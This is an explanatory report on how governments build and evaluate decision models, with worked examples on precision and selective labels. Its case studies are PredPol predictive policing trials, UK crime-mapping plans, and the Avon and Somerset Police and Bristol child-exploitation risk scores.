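# Automated optimisation and decision models in government: crime, health and defence

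## How governments turn data into decisions, and how the results are tested

Public agencies decide which streets a patrol covers, who waits for trial in jail, which patient receives the next donor liver and which building an air force bombs. Many agencies make such choices with a decision model, which is a set of rules or a statistical formula that turns data about a case into a score, class, ranking or recommended action. Some of these models come from machine learning, in which a computer fits the formula to past records. Others consist of rules that officials wrote by hand, and the category is hard to define. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes a task force on automated decision systems that New York City convened in 2018. Its members failed for months to agree on what they were studying, and at one point asked whether an Excel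 spreadsheet qualified.

The ambition behind these tools owes much to military planning. Operations research, which took shape around the Second World War, sought the best course of action through neutral, quantitative analysis. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that opened in 1948 to do research for the US Air Force, was an early centre of this work. During the Vietnam War, the US military scored hamlets by computer. RAND also took its methods to American cities, and in New York its analysts built a model for deciding which fire stations to close. They measured how fast fire engines arrived, because deaths and property damage were too rare and depended on too many other things to be useful measures. Levy and colleagues report that the city gave lieutenants stopwatches and that uncooperative firefighters fudged the times. The statistical study of individuals is older than operations research.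 *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 1928 report in which Ernest Burgess examined, for the chairman of the Illinois parole board, what made parole succeed or fail.

### Three kinds of tool

A risk score estimates how likely a given event is to happen to a person or in a place. For instance, child protection workers in one American county could look up a score from 1 to 20 that reflected a child's likelihood of entering foster care within two years.

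A rule-based classification sorts cases by rules that people wrote rather than rules learned from data. For example, a housing authority may place applicants for rent vouchers in priority groups according to their health or their ties to the area. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research which found that such groups tend to mix several aims, some of which compete.

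Optimisation finds the allocation of limited resources that makes a chosen quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible within set limits. In 2017, Boston's school district offered $15,000 for an algorithm to redraw its bus routes and school start times. The objective combined efficient routes with a fairer spread of start times, subject to health and safety limits. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won with a plan that met these goals. The objective had not included disruption to families, who objected fiercely, and the district abandoned part of the plan.

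The Boston case also shows why the tools are tested differently. An evaluator can compare a risk score with what later happened. A bus timetable or a priority list carries out somebody's preferences, so no later event can prove it correct. People have to debate those preferences and whether the rules express them faithfully.

### From a record to an action

In the county with the 1-to-20 score, a teacher, doctor or police officer reports a family by calling a hotline. A hotline worker records the allegation, and a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. They send one in roughly 30 per cent of cases. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied what happened when the team had a score for some of these decisions.

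Errors can first enter through the data. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an earlier, related tool that drew on records from welfare offices, public health insurance and the county jail. The county had no comparable records for families who paid for private care, so the model had detailed data on some households and almost none on others. Even complete records simplify people's circumstances. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes Peru's household targeting system, which has to represent poverty as data before it can classify a family.

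The developers of the county's tool then fitted a logistic regression to past referrals. This is a formula that adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the sum into a probability. They could not use maltreatment itself as the outcome, since much of it never comes to light. Instead they chose removal to foster care, which Grimon and Mills defend as one of the more reliable signs of severe concern in an agency's records. But agencies and courts decide which children to remove, so a model that predicts removal partly predicts the behaviour of officials. If officials have treated some families more harshly than others, the scores will reproduce that difference.

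A score leads to no action until someone sets a threshold, the value above which a case gets different treatment. A low threshold catches more true cases but disturbs more people needlessly, and statistics cannot determine how many needless disturbances are acceptable for each extra true case. The county set no compulsory threshold. Its workers used the score as decision support, meaning advice to an official who formally makes the decision, and they could override it with their own judgement. Officials can go wrong by following a bad score or by discarding a good one. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which caseworkers received recommendations on which employment programme would suit each jobseeker and largely ignored them.

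The last step is acting on the decision, and a correctly identified child benefits only if the visit helps. A family that the team decides not to visit often never learns that anyone reported it, so it cannot point out a mistake.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people for an event that 100 of them will experience. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is therefore 1 per cent. The model's recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80 per cent, so it correctly flags 80 people. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the event whom it flags, is 10 per cent, so it wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900.

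| | Event occurs | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be correct, is 80 divided by 1,070, or about 7.5 per cent. An official who acts on every flag will be wrong more than twelve times for each time he or she is right. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

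precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate were 20 per cent and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 67 per cent. A vendor's precision figure from one population may therefore mean little in another. The share of all cases classified correctly is even more misleading. It is 89.9 per cent for the model in the table, but would be 99 per cent for a model that flagged nobody.

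The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the lie detector tests used by American security agencies. It found that the number of wrong results depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for calling someone deceptive and the base rate, or the share of people tested who are security risks. An appendix finds that if no more than 1 person in 1,000 is a major security risk, the test would wrongly mark at least hundreds of innocent people as deceptive for each spy it correctly identified, even on optimistic assumptions about accuracy. The council advised the federal government against relying on polygraphs to screen employees. A test can also miss most real cases and still raise many alerts. Outside researchers found that a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 per cent of patients with the condition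 while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens, so about one in five cases scored at 20 per cent should see the event. The flag in the table is perfectly calibrated if officials read it as "7.5 per cent", but badly wrong if they read it as "this person will do it". A model that gave all 10,000 people a risk of 1 per cent would also be calibrated, but it would be no use for choosing among them.

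### Whether using the model helps

All these measures assess how well a model predicts, not whether people are better off because an agency uses it. Liu and colleagues argue that most deployed systems have been tested only on how well they predict.

A model can predict accurately and still lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The hospital uses tumour growth rate to predict survival and reserves treatment for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients whom treatment would have helped now go without it and die sooner, and the model separates short from long survivors better than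 before. Conversely, if a warning prompts help that prevents the predicted event, the prediction turns out to be false and measured accuracy falls. In the paper's simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors act on it has had no effect.

Wisconsin scores pupils on their risk of dropping out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of data and found that the scoring had little or no effect on graduation. Information about the school and district could direct help to pupils about as well as individual scores, because dropping out closely followed inequality between places. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the added value of individual predictions, even where they are highly accurate and effective help exists.

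To learn whether a model helps, an evaluator needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the model. Comparing figures from before and after the launch is less reliable, because agencies tend to adopt models alongside other reforms. If the jail population falls in the year that a court adopts a risk score and prosecutors soften their policy, either change may be the cause. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which the UK government updated in July 2025, asks evaluators to describe exactly what the comparison group received. It recommends that they first consider a randomised trial, which assigns access to the tool, or early access, by chance. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those that nobody recorded, so a later difference in outcomes can be attributed to the tool. Where a trial is impossible,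 evaluators can compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, or compare trends in places that adopted the tool at different times. Both methods rely on assumptions that a trial does not need. The guidance also notes that few impact evaluations of government AI exist so far.

The child protection study is one of the exceptions. Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score across 4,681 cases, and workers consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with access had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Workers with access investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not simply follow the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that it let them concentrate on what was new in the current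 allegation. Gaps in harm between racial and income groups roughly halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. The trial took place in a single county, within a research programme that the tool's developer co-leads. It had no group in which the score decided alone, so the finding that workers with the score would outperform the score alone rests on modelling and is weaker than the finding on injuries.

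### Outcomes that the decision hides

Tests of prediction face a particular problem, called selective labels, in which the decision itself prevents evaluators from seeing some of the outcomes. Suppose judges detain 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 they release commit a new offence. Nobody can observe what the 300 would have done if free. The share of all 1,000 who would offend on release could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if none of the detained would have, to 37 per cent, if all of them would. Every measure of a model's accuracy across the whole group is uncertain for the same reason.

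Detained defendants may differ from released ones with the same age and record, because a judge may have seen something that the database lacks, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Filling the gap by assuming that the two groups are alike can therefore bias the results. For example, if judges release young defendants only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, the data will make young defendants look safer than they are. The same problem affects medical testing, child welfare, policing and financial audits, according to the survey in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

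D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company on whether a model could improve on its loan officers' decisions. When the model refused loans that officers had approved, repayment records showed which of them had been right. When it approved loans that officers had refused, there were no repayments to check. Evaluators can therefore check a model's extra refusals but not its extra approvals, which are the cases that matter to an agency hoping to detain or refuse fewer people.

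A randomised trial solves part of this problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove that if judges are shown a score in a randomly chosen set of cases, the difference in error between judges with and without the score can be calculated, even though neither error rate can. Randomisation gives both groups about the same number of people who would offend if released. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, judges with the score detain 20 more people and 15 fewer released defendants offend. Then, on balance, 15 of the extra detentions prevented an offence and the other 5 were of people who would not have offended. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. For a score used without a judge, it gives only an upper and a lower bound, because judges detained some people the score would have released,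 and no one can observe whether they would have offended. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem more simply by judging the tool by hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

### Who answers for the result

Accountability means an identifiable body has a duty to explain a decision, answer for it, and correct or compensate for errors. To find out who has that duty in a given case, one can ask who set the objective, who can see the rules, who can override a result, and who answers for an error.

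Choosing what a model should predict or optimise is a policy decision, though it is easily mistaken for a technical detail. Santa Clara County in California built a tool to decide which homeless people should get permanent housing first, and its developers had it predict who would cost public services most in the coming year. People who cost more may well need more help, but ranking by cost may also push back young people, whose needs cost little now but a lot later. Levy and colleagues observe that if no elected or appointed body has settled such a choice beforehand, the people who build the model make it. Buying from a company increases this risk, because American procurement is often exempt from the record-keeping and public consultation that apply when an agency makes policy openly. Vendors also treat their methods as trade secrets, which can prevent both the agency and the people affected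 from seeing the rules.

Officials' ability to override a model depends on how much time, information and standing they have. The child protection teams had only minutes to decide on each family, but they knew facts that the model lacked, discussed each case together and were free to disregard the score. An official who works alone, sees little beyond the score and has a target to meet may have the same formal power but be less able to use it.

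Legal duties partly determine who is responsible for an error, but people can still easily shift the blame. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff, hospital personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right". The system had correctly followed the rules that people at the hospital had chosen.

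## Forecasting where crime will happen

A small number of streets account for a large share of a city's crime. Police have long marked these streets on maps and patrolled them more heavily, a practice called hot spots policing. Place-based forecasting software tries to improve on the maps by ranking every small area of a district according to the crime expected there during the next shift. Some other police models score individuals instead.

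The best-known product was PredPol, which grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. The company later changed its name to Geolitica.

### From a burglary report to a patrol map

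PredPol borrowed its model from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while, and a burglary likewise raises the chance of another one in the same place. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the version that officers used in Los Angeles. It divides the map into square boxes with sides of 150 metres, and the crime rate in box *n* at time *t* is

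λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)).

Here λₙ(*t*) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time *t*. The background rate, μₙ, represents the box's year-round risk and is high where the past year's records show many crimes. The sum has one term for each earlier crime in the box, and *t*ᵢ is the time of that crime. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω sets how fast the extra risk fades.

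For illustration, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or one every 100 days, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary adds θω = 0.02, raising the rate to 0.03. A week later the increase has shrunk to 0.02 × exp(−0.7), or about 0.01, so the rate is about 0.02. After 30 days it is about 0.011, almost back to the background rate. If a second burglary happens a week after the first, it adds another 0.02 and the rate rises to about 0.04.

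Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the software estimates this. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω, and calculates for each recorded crime the probability that an earlier one triggered it. In the example, that probability would be about one half for the second burglary, because the boost makes up half of the total rate at that point. The software then recalculates μ, θ and ω from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

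In Los Angeles, the police database sent the date, time, type and address of new crime reports to remote servers every hour. At 4 a.m. the software refitted the model to the previous 365 days of reports and scored every box. It then mapped the 20 highest-scoring boxes for each shift, and officers received the map on paper at roll call. They were told to "get in the box" when they had time and to decide for themselves what to do there.

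The researchers set the size of the boxes on the map to match a city block in one police division, and they chose a year of data by judgement. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which together made up 55 per cent of reported crime. The formula has no term for patrols, so the software cannot distinguish a box where police suppressed crime from one where crime fell by itself.

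### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues ran field trials in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, covering 510 days in total. Each day, the software and a human crime analyst both chose boxes to patrol, and a random draw decided whose map the officers got. The two maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. In Kent, in south-east England, the researchers compared forecasts over 58 days without sending anyone to patrol the boxes, so that trial tested only accuracy.

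The table gives the forecast's recall, which is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes when officers did not have the map in question.

| | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software clearly beat the analysts, but much of its advantage may have come simply from using a longer record of past crimes. The Los Angeles analysts concentrated on crimes from the past few days, and the Kent analyst on places where known repeat offenders spent time. In all three areas in the table, the analyst did about as well as a plain count of the last seven days' crimes. The software's boxes hardly moved. In Southwest, 97 per cent of them were in the same place the next day and 62 per cent after a month, compared with 27 and 3 per cent of the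 analyst's. A count of each box's crimes over the same 365 days would have tested whether the longer record explained the advantage, but the trial did not include one.

To estimate the effect on crime, Mohler and colleagues compared days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. With the software's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At the average level of patrolling, this is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent of the 58 expected with no patrols in the boxes. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and was not statistically significant. *Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing studies from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University, rates the trial "very rigorous" and its strategy effective.

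The trial's figures support a more cautious reading. The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there in their spare time, and they have less of it on days with many crimes. Busy days could therefore have little patrolling and much crime even if patrols prevented nothing. This problem should affect both maps similarly, so the difference between them is better evidence. But that difference, about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.7.

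The random draw also allows a simpler comparison of total crime on software days and analyst days. Foothill division recorded 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest recorded 981 and 986, on 117 days each, and North Hollywood had 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. With about 2,000 crimes on each side, chance typically produces a gap of about 3 per cent, so the trial could have reliably detected only a gap of about 9 per cent or more. The researchers' own estimates imply a gap of about 4 per cent between the software and the analysts, and the trial was too small to confirm or rule out an advantage of that size.

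George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who both worked on the trial, had co-founded PredPol, and five of the study's seven authors held stock in the company. They disclosed this in the paper.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own model and tested it in 2012. RAND reported the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The experiment randomly assigned three police districts to use maps of the blocks where the model predicted a higher risk of property crime, and three matched districts to target places with recent property crime. Both groups received overtime money for special operations. The experiment therefore compared a forecast with an ordinary hot spot map.

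RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts. However, the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest effect. With only three pairs of districts, the district with forecasts would do better in every pair one time in eight by luck alone. The commanders also did not settle on a single plan of action, so the treatment was uneven. RAND judged the predictions useful for directing operations but "not truly predictive", and counted better relations with residents among the successes.

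Philadelphia ran a larger experiment, which asked what police should do with a forecast once they have it. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues describe it in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020). They randomly divided 20 police districts among four conditions:

- officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call;
- a marked police car patrolled the predicted areas and did little else;
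- an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers did the same;
- officers carried on as usual, without access to the software.

The districts spent three months on property crime and three on violent crime. The forecasts came from HunchLab, a machine learning product from another company.

The marked cars reduced the expected number of property crimes in the predicted areas by 31 per cent, and by 40 per cent in the eight hours after a patrol. Neither the unmarked cars nor the roll-call briefings made a meaningful difference. The 31 per cent figure is uncertain because the areas were so small that few crimes happened in them, which the researchers say reduced statistical power. They also doubt that the reductions were large enough to affect property crime across a district or the city. Some results pointed to more violent crime, although the counts were extremely low.

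The Philadelphia experiment gives some evidence for visible patrols in risky places, but it cannot show how much the software contributed, because no district sent a dedicated car to places chosen by an analyst or by a simple count of past crimes. Before-and-after figures from police departments are even weaker evidence. Atlanta piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013, and crime there fell by 8 and 9 per cent while it rose elsewhere in the city. Local events could explain the difference, because the pilot covered only two zones. Atlanta then bought the software for every zone. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found six that met its strictest standard of evidence.

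### What a hit rate for small boxes means

In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked about 23,600 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crime reports. Almost none matched a reported crime. Critics have taken this as proof that the software did not work.

But a low hit rate is normal for boxes this small, because burglary is rare in any one block on any one shift. In Southwest Los Angeles, the software chose 4,680 boxes on the 117 days when officers did not have its map, and 46 crimes fell inside them, or about one for every 100 boxes. The trial's authors counted it as a success, since about ten crimes would have fallen inside the same number of random boxes. The Plainfield figures would be more informative about the software if they came with a similar benchmark, such as the hits from the same number of boxes chosen using a map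 of last year's crimes. Patrols also complicate the count, because a correct forecast counts as a miss if officers deter the burglary.

If 99 boxes out of 100 see no burglary or theft during the shift, a person's presence in one of them is no reason to suspect that person. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson argued that such forecasts should not count towards the "reasonable suspicion" that American police need to stop someone. A low hit rate also limits what patrols can achieve. Even on the estimate from Los Angeles, officers had to spend about 17 hours in the boxes for each crime they prevented.

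The boxes may be too small. In later work on predictive policing, Taylor and a co-author point out that nobody has made a convincing case for any particular scale, and they suggest that researchers consider larger areas. Larger areas would contain more crimes and make effects easier to measure, but patrols would have less precise directions.

### Whether patrols produce the crime they look for

Critics also object to the data, because police records show where officers looked as well as where crime happened. Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same amount of drug possession, an offence that rarely comes to light unless an officer finds it. Past policing has left 60 recorded offences in A and 40 in B. The software sends the patrol to A because it has more records. Officers find ten offences a month there, and nobody looks in B. After ten months the records show 160 offences in A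 and still 40 in B. A now appears to have four times as much drug possession as B, although the actual amount is still the same in both.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process by feeding real drug arrest records from Oakland, California, into an algorithm like PredPol's. According to the R Street Institute, the algorithm would have concentrated patrols in predominantly Black neighbourhoods, where police had made most of their past arrests. Danielle Ensign and colleagues then analysed the loop mathematically. In their model, an area with slightly more crime than its neighbour ends up with nearly all the patrols, because each crime discovered there makes the next visit more likely. This happens even though police divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, which looks fairer than sending every patrol to the top-ranked area. To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose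 giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be in that place.

Defenders of PredPol reply that its Los Angeles forecasts used data on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Victims report most of these offences, so an extra patrol does not in itself increase the number recorded. The figures from Southwest are consistent with this. When officers did not have the software's map, 4.7 per cent of crimes fell inside its boxes, compared with 3.9 per cent when they did. A feedback loop would have raised the share. But the drop amounts to eight crimes and could easily be due to chance.

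A forecast based on victims' reports can overlook places where crime is high and trust in the police is low, because people who distrust the police may not call them. Ensign and colleagues found that residents' reports weaken the feedback loop but do not stop it if the data also include crimes discovered on patrol. The result therefore depends heavily on which records a department uses. According to CEBCP, Shreveport's model drew on juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crime. Ferguson argued at the workshop that an unbiased tool would leave out crimes that police discover themselves, along with public disorder and other minor offences.

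PredPol's two founders and a colleague looked for racial disparities in arrests during the Los Angeles trial. The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between days when officers used the software's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. Officers made more arrests inside the software's boxes, but no more relative to the amount of crime there. This is useful evidence that the software did not make disparities worse than the analysts' maps did. However, the analysts worked from the same department's records, so the comparison would not reveal a bias that both maps shared. Each division's trial also lasted only six to eight months, and a feedback loop may take years to build up.

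### American withdrawals and a British map

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general concluded that there was too little data to show that the software reduced crime. That year Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, found that they learned little new from the software.

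Forecasting continued after the Geolitica brand ended. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and now sells prediction as part of a wider set of police products. Its earlier purchase of HunchLab shows how easily evidence about a model can be lost. When Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote up the Philadelphia experiment, the log files that recorded which variables mattered in each forecast were no longer available because of the change of ownership. In Los Angeles, the public learned basic facts about the police department's prediction programmes only after years of litigation over public records. People who live inside a predicted box have even less information, because they receive no decision that they could appeal.

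Speakers at the National Academies workshop opposed abandoning forecasts altogether. The economist Jens Ludwig called abandoning them a lost opportunity, and the law professor Elizabeth Joh pointed out that the alternative is police discretion, which also has faults. Several speakers wanted an independent body, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, to test police technology before departments adopt it widely.

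In August 2025 the UK government announced a crime map that would show police where offences were concentrating. It provided an initial £4 million, asked for the first prototypes by April 2026, and aimed to have the map operating across England and Wales by 2030. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, runs the project.

UKRI announced more funding in April 2026. Its announcement, *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain’s streets safer*, says that a second phase "will develop" an AI-powered national map showing street-level concentrations of knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behaviour. It reports no working prototype and no test. UKRI's *Safer Streets mission*, a progress page last updated on 27 July 2026, records £3.5 million spent on 27 projects, some of them about violence against women and girls.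 The results it lists include a dashboard on safety in parks, a training tool for police and a study of chatbots, but no prototype of the crime map. Teams may have delivered prototypes privately, but by then UKRI had published no evidence that they had met the deadline or that anyone had compared a forecast with later crime.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, has a separate mapping system for knife crime. *Knife crime crackdown targets hotspots with new mapping tech and school funding* (Ferraris, 2026) reports that ministers plan to send more patrols, live facial recognition and knife detection arches to the streets the system identifies. A £26 million fund will go to 27 police force areas, which the UK government says account for 90 per cent of knife crime in England and Wales.

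UKRI wants its pilots to cut the crimes they target by 30 per cent, starting with knife crime. That is about four times the reduction estimated in Los Angeles, and knife crime is much rarer than burglary or car theft. Very low counts made Philadelphia's violent crime results hard to interpret, and street-level pilots on knife crime are likely to have the same problem. The pilots will also combine the map with community projects and new technology. To learn whether the map itself helps, UKRI would need comparison areas with the same patrols and projects, where police choose streets from an ordinary map of past crimes.

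## Scoring people: Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council

Avon and Somerset Police, the force for Bristol and the surrounding area, has scored adults and children since the mid-2010s, partly in a joint project with Bristol City Council. A wrong score can put a family under suspicion or leave a child in danger without help. This is more serious than a wrong forecast for a city block, which wastes part of a patrol.

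For years few residents knew about this work. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, which Liberty Investigates and WIRED published in June 2026, draws on hundreds of pages that reporters obtained through public records requests. It counts at least 23 models, some of which estimated the risk that a person would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. Avon and Somerset Police's own web page, *Data science*, gives the number of models deployed since 2013 as 40 to 50.

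Two systems held data on most of the people concerned. The Think Family Database has records on close to half a million current and former residents of Bristol, and Avon and Somerset Police designed its Offender Management App to hold data on about 300,000 people.

### What went into the exploitation models

Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent, led a council team that supported children and families. He believed that agencies overlooked children whose lives were getting worse, because each agency had only some of the information about them. A school might know that a child was missing more lessons, and the police might know that the same child had just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time, but neither fact alone might be enough to involve social services. In 2015 council and police staff formed a joint data team, Insight Bristol, which merged records on schooling, housing,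 benefits, social care, health and crime.

In March 2016 a review of a large sexual exploitation case in Bristol criticised local agencies for reacting to abuse instead of looking for it. The team responded with a model to find children at risk, which Insight Bristol (2019) described in an application for a policing award.

The model calculated two scores for each child and kept the higher one. The first added up known warning signs in police data, such as going missing. The second used machine learning to score children by their statistical similarity to those whom Barnardo's, a children's charity, had accepted onto its programme for victims of sexual exploitation. Because either score could flag a child, the combination would miss fewer children than one method alone, but it would also flag more by mistake.

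The team chose the charity's clients because successful prosecutions were rare and often concerned abuse from years earlier. It used each child's record as it stood on the day the charity began helping them. Otherwise, children whose school attendance had recovered with support would have made good attendance look like a sign of exploitation.

The model used more than ninety indicators about each child and their family, including absence and exclusion from school, homelessness, teenage pregnancy, mental health, drugs and domestic abuse. It also measured how many of the child's contacts carried risk. Police records rarely show that two people know each other, so the software linked any two people who appeared together in at least three events, such as the same crime or missing person report.

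Many of these facts are more common in poor families. The council argued that ethnicity could not affect the results because the model did not use it. Writing for the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Hurfurt (2021) replied in *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is* that other factors, such as receiving free school meals, can be more common in some ethnic groups and so reintroduce the disparity. The objection is sound, but it does not show how large the effect was in Bristol.

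A second model covered criminal exploitation, in which adults use children to commit crimes. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* describes the model as a simple sum of risk factors in police data, such as drugs intelligence, and explains that it did not use machine learning because there was no clearly defined group of known victims to learn from. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that the model also drew on rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. These accounts conflict, but they may describe different versions.

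### What staff were meant to do with a score

Staff who looked up a child in the database saw a score from 1 to 100 and a short text listing the child's risk indicators. A presentation by Davies (2020) reported 600 users and about 5,000 searches a month. Insight Bristol hoped the scores would reveal children whom no agency was helping and alert caseworkers to dangers they had not considered. Insight Bristol also ranked schools by their pupils' risk, and the council used the ranking to allocate social care staff.

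The police received a weekly list of children at heightened risk. *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report*, from the national inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA), describes how Operation Topaz, a specialist police team, compared the list with its own flags. The resulting list of possible victims went to a meeting of the agencies every four weeks. In June 2020 the police and their partners identified more than 1,000 children at heightened risk across the force area.

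The model also scored adults, based on the risk in their social networks. The team avoided calling high scorers offenders, because the model could not distinguish an abuser from a witness, an informant or a vulnerable person. Instead, the team labelled the output "CSE Risk – Subjects Over 18", where CSE stands for child sexual exploitation.

The scores were decision support, and both agencies maintain that a professional always made the decision.

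### A test on the children the model had learned from

Insight Bristol reported that 69 per cent of the people the sexual exploitation model identified belonged to the charity's group (its precision), and that the model found 94 per cent of that group (its recall). But the team tested the model on the same children they had used to train it. A model can perform well on its training cases and still fail on new ones, so a fair test would have kept some known victims out of the training data.

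The team also counted the other 31 per cent as newly discovered children at risk. Some may well have been, since much exploitation never comes to light, but others may have been false alarms. If every unconfirmed flag counts as a discovery, no flag can be recorded as a false positive. The test therefore shows only that the model's precision on this group was between 69 and 100 per cent.

Later claims were higher still. The council told Big Brother Watch in 2021 that precision was about 80 per cent. Hurfurt calculated from this that about 90 of the 450 children flagged at the time may have been wrongly identified. The council's analysis in September 2020 had rated both precision and recall "Very Strong". That month, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, published tests of models in four other areas. These models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten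 of their flags were wrong. IICSA concluded that agencies should use such predictions only as a supplement.

Davies later recalled that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers. The model could still have had high precision. A model trained on children whom agencies have already found will tend to flag others they have already found, and those children's caseworkers gain little from the flag.

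### How the models failed when their inputs changed

The police wanted to score children across the whole force area, which covers five councils, but the database covered only Bristol. By 2019 the team had retrained the sexual exploitation model on the smaller set of indicators that Bristol and Somerset both collected, accepting less detail in return for wider coverage. The police then tried to agree data sharing with the other councils, but when this stalled, they stopped using Bristol's council data and relied only on their own records.

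A girl might miss school, have a mental health concern on file and live in a family behind with the rent, but never have come to the attention of the police. The original model could use those facts to raise her score, but a model built on police records would have no data that could raise it.

Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the project in 2023 for Bristol and Somerset councils. Staff told the reviewers that children they expected to see were missing from the results. One staff member had complained by email that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. Another used to check all 30 names on a list but had largely stopped because it took too long. Social Finance called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the project. The council judged the exploitation models "not fit for operational use", and they were shut down in May 2023, according to The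 Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026).

The loss of council data is a convincing explanation for the decline, but the evidence for it consists of staff accounts. Social Finance planned its own tests but had to drop them because it could not find the source code or the variables. The police could have scored the same group of known victims before and after the switch and compared how many each version found. This simple check would have produced better evidence and perhaps an earlier warning.

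### What the police audit figures mean

The force also gave reporters more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models it had used or tested between 2017 and 2024. WIRED passed them to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Eticas found that most models had low precision and that some measures changed sharply, which it considered unusual for well-governed models in use.

The worst example was a model for predicting burglars. Its precision stayed below 10 per cent for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. As with the forecasts for small boxes in Los Angeles, low precision is normal when predicting a rare crime. If 1 person in 200 on file committed a burglary, a model with 8 per cent precision would still find burglars 16 times as often as random selection. Such a model might help an agency decide whom to offer support, but it is too imprecise for deciding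 whom to suspect.

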